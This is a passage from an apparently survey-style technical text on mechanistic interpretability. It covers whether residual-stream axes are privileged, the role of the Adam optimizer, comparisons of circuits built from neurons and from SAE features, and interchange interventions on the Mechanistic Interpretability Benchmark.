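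de Varda and colleagues tested whether the axes carry meaning, in a study from November 2026. They used 12 language models from six families: GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Pythia and Mamba, whose members range from 124 million to 3 billion parameters. (Mamba isn't a transformer, but it also has a residual stream.) They compared the axes with three kinds of target: the residual coordinates of another model, brain activity in people reading the same sentences, and linguistic properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical.

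The procedure matches axes one at a time. For each target dimension $y_j$, the researchers found the one residual coordinate $x_{m(j)}$ that correlated most strongly with it on a training set, whether positively or negatively. They then measured the correlation $r$ on sentences they had held back and averaged over the $n$ target dimensions:

$$s = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \sigma_j\; r\big(x_{m(j)},\, y_j\big)$$

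where $\sigma_j$ is +1 or −1, according to the sign of the correlation in training. They repeated this with ten random rotations of the model's activations. A rotation preserves all the distances between sentences, so if the original axes were arbitrary, the score would stay the same. They also trained a rotation to make the score as high as possible.

Between models, the average score on 627 sentences was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with randomly rotated ones. The drop was small but occurred in all 12 comparisons, each between Pythia 160M and another model. One of the 12 was Pythia 160M trained from a different seed. Its score was higher, at 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about the same amount. In two brain-imaging experiments, rotation reduced the score from 0.065 to 0.054 and from 0.071 to 0.052, and all 12 models showed a drop in both.

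The linguistic targets were word endings, grammar, word categories, sensory associations and emotional tone. The original axes scored 0.018 to 0.054 higher than the random ones on average, and did better in nine to 12 of the models, depending on the target. The trained rotation scored 0.59 to 0.78, far higher than the original axes on every target. A single rotation fitted to all the linguistic targets together did almost as well as separate ones. De Varda and colleagues call the original axes "partially canonical" because they are better than random but much worse than the best.

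The trained rotation can reach a high optimum because a stream with hundreds of dimensions has enough axes to align a separate one with the best direction for each of a few dozen properties. The rotation's success mainly confirms that these properties have directions. It is also evidence against treating the original coordinates as the model's natural variables, since the same information is much easier to find along other axes.

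The random score matters just as much for localization claims. Choosing the best match among hundreds gave 0.25 of the 0.27 even when the axes were arbitrary. A researcher who searches a stream for the coordinate that best tracks some property will nearly always find a fairly good one, and most of its apparent specialization may come from the search. Repeating the search after a random rotation takes little compute and shows how much of that specialization the search explains. If the best original coordinate is no better than the best rotated one, the result supports a direction but gives no reason to single out the coordinate.

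de Varda and colleagues also trained linear readouts to predict each linguistic property from the whole stream. In every model, the readout weights were concentrated on fewer coordinates with the original axes than with random ones. A property that looks spread out after a rotation may therefore look somewhat more localized in the model as released. The researchers suggest that sparse readouts could limit interference between computations, but they didn't test this.

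Most of the preference develops during training. The comparison covered pairs of Pythia models with different seeds at 29 points in training and at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The gap between original and rotated axes averaged 0.003 before training, which is not reliably different from zero, and 0.014 at the end. The largest increase came late, after about 60 billion tokens.

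### The Adam explanation

If the architecture treats all rotations alike, something in training must not. The main suspect is Adam, the usual method for updating a model's weights. It divides the update for each weight by the typical size of that weight's own gradient:

$$\Delta\theta_i = -\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i} + \varepsilon}$$

Here $m_i$ is a running average of the gradient for weight $i$, $v_i$ is a running average of its square, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose two weights have gradients of 3 and 1. On its first step, Adam changes both by the same amount, so it moves diagonally. If we first rotate the axes so that one lies along the gradient, Adam moves along the gradient. Adam's step therefore depends on the axes, while plain gradient descent moves along the gradient in both cases.

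*An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) describes two transformers that differ only by a rotation of the residual stream and are trained on the same data in the same order. Their outputs are the same at every step under stochastic gradient descent (SGD) but diverge under Adam.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah came to suspect, by elimination, that the Adam optimizer causes the outliers. Outliers remained when they replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all axes alike. Rounding errors seemed an unlikely cause, since rotating the trained model had barely affected its loss. They then trained a model with the same fixed random rotation between the residual stream and every layer. The stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, but its activations had heavy tails when rotated into the axes of the layers' weights, which are the axes Adam works with. In a second model, each layer had its own rotation,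 and the outliers nearly disappeared. Both models performed as well as an ordinary one, so transformers don't need special axes in the stream to work well.

Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the outliers, at least in a model of this size.

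Caples and Neuhaus's finding is weaker evidence about meaning, because they measured how unequal the coordinates are, while de Varda and colleagues measured whether coordinates in different models respond to the same things. De Varda and colleagues name Adam only as a possible source of this similarity and suggest how it could arise. Adam scales each weight of the down projection separately, which may leave some residual coordinates with most of their input from a few MLP neurons. Those coordinates would then respond to much the same text as the neurons. Since different models can learn similar neurons, they could end up with similar coordinates too. Applying the matching procedure to models trained with SGD would test this explanation.

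*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains a 124-million-parameter transformer less well after a random rotation of its parameters, so the usual parameter axes must help. But that rotation mixes weights from across the network, and a rotation confined to each layer did less harm. Adam can benefit from keeping individual weights separate without needing any particular axes in the residual stream.

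Adam also affects the axes inside attention heads. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function but had differently rotated query and key spaces. Under Adam, the two models in each pair diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine where their heads attend differed by 56 percent. They did not diverge under plain gradient descent.

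Muon, a newer optimizer, treats rotated copies alike in principle, although rounding errors eventually made Singh's pairs diverge. If Adam makes the axes distinctive, they should be less distinctive in models trained with Muon. Some distinctiveness may remain because developers who use such methods often still train the embeddings and the final matrix with Adam-style updates, as Gong and colleagues note.

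### Models trained from different seeds

So far the rotated model has been a deliberate copy. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, May 2026) claims that transformers with the same architecture, trained independently from different seeds, compute the same function in residual streams that differ by a random rotation. If so, a single matrix multiplication could carry a direction found in one model over to another.

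McCann studied nine Pythia models, each with 70 million parameters and 512 residual coordinates. An SAE trained on one model usually failed on the others. Its reconstructions were worse than predicting the average activation at most of the later points in the network. McCann then ran two models on the same text and found the rotation that best aligned their activations. Applying this rotation before the SAE raised the explained variance to between 85 and 99 percent. A tiny transformer trained to check brackets gave similar results.

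The rotations were large. McCann measured the distance of each one from the identity matrix, which would mean no rotation at all. For a random rotation in 512 dimensions the expected distance is

$$\lVert R - I \rVert_F \approx \sqrt{2 \times 512} = 32.00$$

and the average was 31.99. A random reordering of the coordinates would be almost as far away, so this figure doesn't show that the axes are thoroughly mixed. McCann therefore searched for the closest reordering as well, and the rotations were only about 7 percent closer to it, which is what one would expect by chance.

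This is compatible with the finding that independently trained models share some preference for the same axes, because that preference is very small. The Pythia models that de Varda and colleagues followed through training ended with gaps of 0.009 to 0.017, and an average over many coordinates can detect a difference too small to see in the overall shape of a rotation. The axes of two models may be almost unrelated, with a slight tendency to agree.

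It is much less certain that the models differ only by a rotation. Good reconstruction is a weak test of this, because the SAEs for the bracket model also explained 94 to 98 percent of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. Comparing individual features is more informative. In the Pythia models, the correlation between a feature's activations in two seeds rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after the rotation, but many features still activated on different text. McCann also found that the weights of the bracket models could not be aligned nearly as well as their activations, and left models with more than 10 billion parameters for future work.

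Another problem with treating the result as the symmetry derived above is that the symmetry requires one rotation for the whole network, whereas McCann fitted a separate one at each point in the stream. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, compared two 125-million-parameter transformers after aligning the directions from which they read their final predictions. In the middle layers, their directions for the same concepts were still about 90 degrees apart, as unrelated directions would be. A rotation that matches two models at the output may therefore fail in the middle, so a researcher who wants to transfer a direction should fit the rotation at the layer where it will be used.

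Oskin's other experiments suggest that the choice of axes is largely arbitrary. In 25 training runs with 13 different rotations built into the network, the models reached the same quality. Models also adopted a randomly chosen basis when the training objective rewarded them for it, and their quality on later tests did not drop.

The same caution applies to different checkpoints of one model. In a single test on one layer of Pythia 70M, McCann trained an SAE on an early checkpoint and applied it to the final one. The SAE reconstructed the final checkpoint's activations worse than predicting their average would. A rotation raised the explained variance to 73 percent, compared with 91 percent on the early checkpoint. Someone who tracks a direction through training may therefore conclude that the model has lost a property when the direction for that property has only rotated.

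Whole heads and MLP blocks need no rotation, but claims about them don't automatically transfer between seeds either. McCann matched the components of the bracket models as closely as possible and used the ablation effects in one model to predict those in four others. The correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69, even though the models behaved almost identically. A claim such as "this behaviour depends on head 3" can therefore hold under every rotation of the original model but be false of a model trained from a different seed.

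## Which unit gives the smallest faithful circuit

Smaller circuits are easier to read, so researchers often compare units by how many it takes to reproduce a behaviour. In the first such comparison on subject-verb agreement, circuits made of SAE features were much smaller than circuits made of neurons. In a later one, the two were about the same size. Most of the change came from taking the later comparison's neurons from the hidden layer of the MLP block, which has a privileged basis, instead of from the block's output, which doesn't.

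### Features against neurons in 2024

Both comparisons use four kinds of unfinished sentence, and the model has to continue each with the verb form that matches the subject.

| Sentence type | Example | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
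| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

In the third example, a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get the answer wrong. Each sentence is paired with one that differs only in the number of the subject, such as "The parent" instead of "The parents". Researchers estimate how much patching each unit between the two sentences would affect the choice of verb, and the units with the largest estimated effects make up the circuit.

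Marks and colleagues ran this test on Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. They built feature circuits from SAEs for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream, then used the same method to build neuron circuits from the plain coordinates of those vectors. About 100 feature nodes explained most of Pythia's performance, and about 500 explained most of Gemma's. With neurons, explaining only half took around 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. Ablating a few feature nodes removed the behaviour, while achieving the same effect with neurons required ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

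These scores cover only the last two thirds of each circuit, because early layers mostly process specific words and the test sentences contained different words from the ones used to find the circuits. The circuits that the researchers read were much less faithful, scoring only 0.21 in both Pythia and Gemma. To keep the labelling manageable, the researchers had chosen small circuits for agreement across a relative clause, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma.

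SAE error terms made the feature circuits look smaller than they were. Each error term whose score passed the threshold counted as one node in the circuit, although it is a vector with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Marks and colleagues acknowledged that such a node can't be fairly compared with a neuron, so they repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for the attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Part of the feature circuits' performance therefore depended on nodes that nobody could interpret.

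### Neurons from the hidden layer

Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 others to test it. They compared coordinates from the same three places as before, along with MLP neurons. With the same scoring method, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP-output coordinates. The neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits.

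The factor was again about 100 in Gemma 2 2B, one of the two models in the original study, and Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern. Using SAEs with about four times as many features in Gemma 2 2B made little difference to the size of the SAE circuits.

Suppose that a single neuron signals a plural subject by adding the vector (1, −1, 1, −1) to the block's output. A circuit needs one node to capture this signal if its units are neurons, but four if its units are output coordinates, and in a real model it could need thousands. The scores Arora and colleagues measured are consistent with this explanation. MLP neurons had more extreme scores than the other coordinates, so a few of them accounted for more of the total effect. The best neurons were also spread across the model's layers, whereas the best MLP-output coordinates were concentrated in the last two.

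Many of the neurons had roles that fit the task. In the circuit for "The secretaries near the cars", neurons in the middle layers tracked the grammatical number of the noun at "secretaries" and "near". Neurons in the last layers were active at "cars", just before the verb, and tracked the number of the verb. One neuron in layer 17 responded to plural nouns in several languages.

The circuit sizes count a neuron once for each token where it appears, so one neuron in layer 19 counts as three nodes, at "secretaries", "near" and "cars". Each test ablated only one kind of unit, so the attention heads kept working in the tests of MLP neurons. The results show how few neurons the model needs when its attention is intact, and the heads may be largely responsible for carrying the subject's number to the verb.

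### Integrated gradients

Attribution patching takes the least compute of any method for scoring hundreds of thousands of units, but it uses the gradient at a single point, so its estimates can be badly wrong when a unit's effect levels off.

Suppose raising an activation from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the logit difference, and raising it further adds nothing. The activation is 3 on the original sentence and 0 on its partner, so the true effect of swapping them is 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so attribution patching estimates the effect as 3 × 0 = 0 and the unit looks irrelevant.

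Integrated gradients, the method used in both comparisons, avoids this by sampling the gradient along the way:

1. Record the unit's activation on the original sentence, $a$, and on its partner, $a'$.
2. Set the activation to $n$ evenly spaced values between the two. With ten steps, these are 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 3.
3. Compute the gradient of the measure $m$ at each value.
4. Average the gradients and multiply by the total change in the activation.

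$$IG = (a - a')\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a' + \frac{i}{n}(a - a')}$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 at the first three values and 0 at the other seven. The average is 0.3, so the estimate is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, close to the true effect. The drawback is the compute required, since Arora and colleagues needed ten backward passes. The estimate can also be imprecise because it relies on few samples.

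### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) instead simplifies the model during the backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, based it on layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. Arora and colleagues developed the same approach at about the same time and were the first to apply it to individual MLP neurons. For a model like Llama, it works as follows:

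1. Run the model normally on both sentences and record the activations.
2. Before the backward pass, fix the attention weights and the normalization factors at the values they had on the original sentence.
3. Do the same inside each MLP neuron. The gate's nonlinearity multiplies its input $g$ by a factor $s$ that depends on $g$. With $s$ fixed, the neuron computes $a = s\,g\,u$, where $u$ is its other input.
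4. Calculate the gradients in this simplified model, and halve them wherever two signals multiply each other, as $g$ and $u$ do.
5. Multiply the result, $\rho$, by the change in the unit's activation.

$$RelP = (a - a')\,\rho$$

The halving prevents double counting. If $s = 1$, $g = 2$ and $u = 3$, the neuron's activation is 6. The usual product of input and gradient gives 6 for $g$ and another 6 for $u$, twice the activation in total. Halving gives each of them 3, so the total matches the activation. Without this rule, the score of a path would double every time the path passed through an MLP block.

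RelP can be far more accurate than attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both with exact patching on 100 pairs of sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. On SAE features for subject-verb agreement in Pythia 70M, RelP and integrated gradients found circuits of similar faithfulness, but RelP needed less computation.

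RelP closed the remaining gap between MLP neurons and SAE features. Using it, Arora and colleagues reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 neurons, similar to their results with SAE features. They tested every circuit in the original model, so RelP's simplifications affected which neurons they chose but not how they scored the circuits.

### How much each change contributed

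Changing the unit made the larger difference. It reduced circuit size by a factor of about 100 with the same scoring method, and RelP then closed the fairly small gap that remained. Arora and colleagues don't give a single factor for RelP, so we can't say exactly how much of the improvement came from each change.

RelP slightly improved the circuits made from MLP SAEs but didn't help those made from residual-stream SAEs. With integrated gradients alone, the researchers would have concluded that neurons need larger circuits than features do. A comparison that uses one scoring method for every unit can therefore still favour some units.

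Arora and colleagues also found circuits without the partner sentences, measuring each activation against zero instead, and MLP neurons again needed much smaller circuits than the other coordinates. They kept the earlier rule for SAE error terms, which let a feature circuit include a whole error vector and count it as one node. Neuron circuits had no such advantage, which makes their performance more impressive.

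However, subject-verb agreement is a narrow behaviour, and the result may not extend to every task or measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders on 30 prompts by replacement score, roughly the share of influence on the output that passes through interpretable units rather than error nodes. With 10 to 100 active units per token, the Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons, but the TopK transcoders did not. On that measure, some learned features still give a more complete account than neurons for their size.

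A circuit with few neurons may still have many connections. When Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed the weaker connections between them, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80 percent. A diagram that large would be unreadable, and the researchers acknowledge that even the neurons in a reasonably complete circuit are too many for a person to interpret easily.

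### The state-capital circuit in neurons

Arora and colleagues also repeated Lindsey and colleagues' Dallas, Texas and Austin study, using neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of transcoder features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For each question, they kept the neurons that contributed at least 0.5 percent of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens.

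This gave 257 neurons for the Dallas question. The researchers had already excluded 12 neurons by hand because they were active at many token positions in every dataset. This makes the circuit easier to read, but a neuron that is always active may still be necessary for the answer. They then read automatically generated descriptions of the 257 neurons and picked out 23 that seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, which matched the categories in the earlier study:

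| Group | Neurons | Top answer changed when steered |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Yes |
| State | 6 | No |
| Dallas | 2 | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | Yes |

To test the groups, the researchers multiplied the activations in each one by a number between −4 and 4 and let the model continue. The output changed in line with the label for every group but one. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. The exception was the "state" group. Its neurons may matter less than their descriptions suggest, or other neurons may perform the same function. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

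The agreement between the studies is good evidence that two different models represent the state on the way from the city to the capital, and that changing this representation changes the answer. It is much weaker evidence that either model organizes the task into the six groups. The researchers knew the categories before they chose the neurons, and they left out 234 of the 257. With so many to choose from, they could fairly easily have found a few that fit each label. Steering random groups of the same size would show how much the selection matters.

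A further test covered all 50 questions, so hand selection is less of a problem there. The researchers took the neuron with the highest score in the "say a capital" group and varied its activation from zero to twice its normal value. In most of the questions, changing this one neuron was enough to switch the model's top answer between the capital and the name of the state. This supports the claim that, in this model, the step from a state to its capital depends heavily on that neuron.

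Many transcoder features closely match single neurons, which also makes agreement between neurons and transcoders less surprising. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, in attribution graphs from nearly all the transcoders they tested, such features made up at least 40 percent of the nodes in the last third of the layers. In early layers, the share was at most a third. Two graphs of the same model can therefore agree in late layers partly because they contain the same units under different names. This can't fully explain the state-capital result, which compared two different models.

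### Comparing sizes across units

Simply counting nodes works well when the nodes are of one kind. It is misleading when one circuit consists of attention heads and another of single coordinates, because a head contains many coordinates. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, propose a weighted edge count to make such circuits comparable. Including a component counts as including all its outgoing connections, and including part of a component counts as including the same fraction of each connection:

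$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v) \in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are components joined by a connection, $N_u$ is the set of coordinates of $u$, and $N_C$ is the set of coordinates in the circuit. Dividing the result by the number of connections in the whole model gives a percentage.

Suppose that a model has 100 connections, and that one attention head has 768 output coordinates and connections to 10 later components. Three circuits might include different parts of this head:

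| Included in the circuit | Number of nodes | Weighted edge count | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole head, all 10 connections | 1 | 10 × 768/768 = 10 | 10% |
| 192 coordinates, all 10 connections | 192 | 10 × 192/768 = 2.5 | 2.5% |
| The whole head, 2 connections | 1 | 2 × 768/768 = 2 | 2% |

The second circuit has by far the most nodes, but its weighted edge count is a quarter of the first circuit's. The third circuit is the smallest because it specifies where the head's output goes, which can't be read from a list of nodes.

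The benchmark also measures each method's faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the connections to all of them. One of its scores is the area between the resulting curve and a perfect faithfulness of 1, so 0 is the best score. With attribution patching on the Mary and John sentences in GPT-2 small, circuits chosen by connection scored 0.03 and circuits chosen by node scored 0.38. Mueller and colleagues think this is probably because each node brings many connections with it. The result partly reflects the benchmark's use of connections to measure size.

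The weighted count doesn't settle whether neurons or SAE features give smaller circuits. The benchmark defines a neuron as any coordinate of a hidden vector, which usually has the same dimension as the residual stream. This is the definition that had made neuron circuits look so large. One could apply the formula to MLP neurons instead. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 of them per layer, so 200 distinct neurons in one layer would count as 1.4 percent of that block's connections.

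For SAE features, the same calculation would depend on the size of the dictionary. In a dictionary with 32,768 entries, 200 features make up 0.6 percent, and in one twice as large they make up 0.3 percent. The circuit would seem to shrink even if the features and their effects stayed the same. An error term covers every coordinate of the vector and would arguably have to count as a whole component. Until researchers agree on a measure, it is safest to compare circuits by reporting the number of nodes, the number of connections and the treatment of error terms separately.

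### Neurons and components on one task

In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) directly compared small units with whole components on the Mary and John task in Llama 3.2 1B. They used CircuitKIT, a software library for finding and testing circuits, kept the top 70 percent of units at each level, and scored the connections with either the plain gradient or integrated gradients.

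Each circuit was tested in two ways. The patching test replaces all activations outside the circuit with those from a contrasting sentence, and the ablation test sets them to zero. In both tests, a score of 1 means the circuit behaves like the full model, and a score of 0 means it does no better than the full model does on the contrasting sentence.

| Unit | Scoring method | Units kept | Patching | Ablation |
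|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Plain gradient | 825,754 of 1,179,648 | 0.893 | −0.350 |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 825,754 of 1,179,648 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| Components | Plain gradient | 371 of 528 | 0.958 | 0.215 |
| Components | Integrated gradients | 371 of 528 | 1.000 | 0.346 |

With integrated gradients, both circuits passed the patching test perfectly, and the component circuit did somewhat better under ablation. The neuron circuit has more than 2,000 times as many nodes, although both circuits keep 70 percent of their units. The experiment doesn't show which unit gives the smallest circuit, because neither circuit is small. Seth and colleagues also used only one random seed.

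Most of these "neurons" aren't MLP neurons either. The model has 131,072 MLP neurons, and the remaining 1,048,576 units exactly match the number of output coordinates of its attention heads, so about 89 percent of the units are coordinates that no nonlinearity acts on individually. For MLP blocks, CircuitKIT can use either the hidden layer or the block's output. This experiment used the hidden layer, but the default is the output, so a user who asks for "neurons" without changing the setting will get the coordinates that gave such large circuits in the first comparison.

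The scoring method mattered much more for neurons than for components. Switching from the plain gradient to integrated gradients raised the ablation score by 0.59 for neurons and by 0.13 for components. With the plain gradient, the neuron circuit on its own ranked the wrong name above the right one. Arora and colleagues also found that the method made little difference for connections between whole components in Llama 3.1 8B. On the benchmark's area score, where lower is better, RelP averaged 0.08 over five tasks, no better than the plain gradient and only slightly better than the best version of integrated gradients, at 0.10. A rough scoring method may therefore be good enough to compare a few hundred components, yet make neurons look like a worse unit than they are.

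## Which unit isolates a single variable

Some units that reproduce a whole behaviour well may be too coarse to separate one quantity from the rest of the computation. A model answering a multiple-choice question, for example, might first work out that the fourth option is right and then look up that option's letter. If one unit represents only the position "fourth", a researcher should be able to change it without changing the letters or the question.

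### Interchange interventions

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark includes tests of this kind, separate from its circuit tests. Each starts from a simple algorithm that the model might be using. For two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues use the method children learn at school. To add 17 and 25, one adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes down the 2 and carries the 1 to the tens digits, which gives 42. In 30 + 47, the ones digits add up to only 7, so the carry is 0. If this 0 replaces the carry in 17 + 25, the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the result is 32.

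Suppose that some unit in a language model holds the carry. A researcher can test this by running the model on 30 + 47, which has no carry, storing the unit's activation, and inserting it while the model works on 17 + 25. The model should then answer 32. If it answers 42, the swap did nothing, and if it answers 77, the unit was too large and included information about the whole sum 30 + 47. This procedure, called an interchange intervention, is activation patching with a specific prediction. Since 32 is the wrong answer to both sums, the model is unlikely to give it by accident.

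The score is the share of input pairs on which the model and the algorithm agree after the same swap:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{(b,\,c)} \big[\, M(b \mid u = u_c) = A(b \mid X = X_c) \,\big]$$

Here $b$ is the input the model runs on, $c$ is the input that supplies the new value, $M$ is the model with unit $u$ swapped, and $A$ is the algorithm with variable $X$ swapped. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise.

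### Learned directions and learned masks

To find a direction that passes this test, researchers use training. The best-known method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe it in a general form. For ordinary directions, it works like this:

1. Choose a hidden vector, such as the residual stream of the last token after a certain layer, and decide how many dimensions the variable may take up.
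2. Start with that many random directions, all of unit length and at right angles to each other, and write them as the rows of a matrix $U$.
3. Run the model on both inputs of a pair. Replace only the part of the activation $h$ that lies along these directions with the matching part of the other activation, $h'$.
4. Let the later layers finish, and compare the model's prediction with the algorithm's answer after the same swap.
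5. Adjust the directions by gradient descent to make the algorithm's answer more probable. The model's own weights stay fixed.
6. After training on many pairs, measure the accuracy on new ones.

The swap in step 3 is

$$h_{new} = h + U^\top U\,(h' - h)$$

With a single direction, this is the formula for patching along a direction given earlier.

A mask works with axes that already exist and learns which of them to swap:

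$$h_{new} = h + \mu \odot (h' - h)$$

Each entry of $\mu$ is 1 if the intervention swaps that coordinate and 0 if it doesn't, and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The same method can select SAE features instead of coordinates, in which case it encodes both activations, swaps the chosen features and decodes the result.

DAS can isolate some properties that a mask over coordinates can't. Suppose one property lies along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) and another along (0.71, −0.71). Swapping either coordinate alone mixes the two properties, and swapping both coordinates transfers both. DAS can swap the value along the first diagonal and leave the second unchanged.

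Both methods learn from the algorithm's answers, but DAS can fit them much more flexibly. A mask for Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, one for each residual coordinate, and can only include or exclude existing coordinates. DAS adjusts 4,096 coefficients for every direction it learns. It would therefore be surprising if DAS did worse, and Mueller and colleagues treat its score as a standard for judging methods that don't build their features from the answers.

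### Scores on the benchmark

The benchmark covers GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Its variable tests use multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, easy school science questions, facts about cities, two-digit addition and the sentences about Mary and John. The researchers did not run every test on every model, and they left out examples that a model got wrong before any intervention.

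The input pairs are designed so that different variables predict different answers. Suppose the right answer to one question is D, the fourth of four options, while the other question labels its options P, Q, R and S and its right answer is Q, the second. Swapping in the second question's answer position should make the model output B, the second letter in the first question's list. Swapping in the answer's letter should make it output Q. For cities, the variables are country, continent and language. Half the questions ask about the attribute that the intervention swaps and half ask about another one, so an intervention that changed all three attributes, or none, would be right only about half the time.

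For each method, the researchers tried a few token positions at every layer of the residual stream. The table gives the percentage accuracy averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| What is swapped | Answer position (Llama) | City's continent (Llama) | Carry (Llama) | Carry (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned with DAS | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) | 31 (35) |
| Coordinates chosen by a mask | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) | 33 (43) |
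| Principal components chosen by a mask | 53 (74) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) | 32 (44) |
| SAE features chosen by a mask | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) | 32 (44) |
| The whole vector | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) | 29 (35) |

DAS generally performs best, followed by masks on plain coordinates. DAS also had the smallest errors in the logit difference on the Mary and John sentences.

SAE features never beat plain coordinates on average. At the best layer, they beat coordinates by one point in three cases, all in Gemma 2 2B. The comparison is fair because the masks for both were trained on the same answers. The SAEs came from the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections. The result is evidence against using them to isolate a variable that a researcher can already name, but not against using them to discover new variables.

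Mueller and colleagues describe this result as showing that SAE features are no better than neurons, but here too they use "neuron" to mean any coordinate of a hidden vector. Most of these tests were in the residual stream, so the result isn't evidence about MLP neurons. It isn't strong evidence for residual coordinates either, because a mask can include hundreds of them and might work as well after a random rotation.

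In some cases, researchers can isolate a variable by choosing the right layer and token, without selecting directions within the vector. On the colour questions, swapping the whole residual stream vector at one token transferred the letter of the answer with 99 to 100 percent accuracy at the best layer of each of the three models tested. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, swapping it at the best layer for the answer's position transferred the position with 99 percent accuracy. The whole vector did badly on average because at other layers it carries both variables or neither.

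The clearest failure is the carry in two-digit addition. In half of the pairs, the tens digits match but the carries differ, as in 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. The other pairs are random, and the carries differ in about half of them. An intervention with no effect should therefore score about 25 percent, and in Gemma nothing averaged more than 33 percent. Mueller and colleagues consider these results to be at chance and see only faint signs of success in Llama. Part of the difference may be that Llama's tokenizer keeps a two-digit number as one token while Gemma's splits it into digits. The models may also have no carry variable, since there are competing accounts of how they add, or they may store it in a form that no set of directions can capture.

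### Nonlinear maps

If directions can't capture some variables, a more flexible map might. The BlackboxNLP workshop tested this in 2025 with an open competition on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team entered the part on variables, with two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through tanh, a function that maps every value to between −1 and 1. The other also adds a small neural network during training.

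Both did better than DAS on cities in Llama 3.1 8B, raising the average for country from 58 to 70 percent and the averages for continent and language by eight or nine points. The gains on multiple-choice questions were smaller. On the carry, the tanh version scored 53 percent against 54 for DAS, and the team didn't enter the other version. The simpler method did about as well as the more complex one on cities, so most of the improvement there didn't require a very flexible map.

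Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible map may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. They draw on a theorem by Sutter and colleagues, which holds that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, it can perfectly match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task.

The carry shows how this could happen. Suppose every sum gives the model a different hidden vector. A sufficiently flexible map can compute the carry from the vector for 17 + 25 and write a 1 in a slot labelled "carry". After the swap, the reverse map turns the slots back into a hidden vector, which can be any vector that makes the model answer 32. The map has then done the arithmetic, and the model has only supplied a distinct vector for each sum and a way to output "32".

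The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable and that no two of them share a hidden vector at any layer. For every possible output, each layer must have some hidden vector that produces it. The network must also have enough units to lay out the algorithm's steps in order, and it must solve the task. These conditions are mild, but the theorem only proves that a map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe it as extreme overfitting and note that nothing guarantees that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs.

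Experiments suggest that nonlinear maps can often isolate a variable where linear maps have difficulty. In one experiment, researchers trained a three-layer network to take four short vectors and decide whether the first two are equal if and only if the last two are. With linear maps, whether the first two vectors are equal was much harder to find in the third layer than in the earlier ones. With a nonlinear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers. The claim that this variable is in the early layers but not the last therefore holds only when the unit is a direction, not when it is nonlinear.

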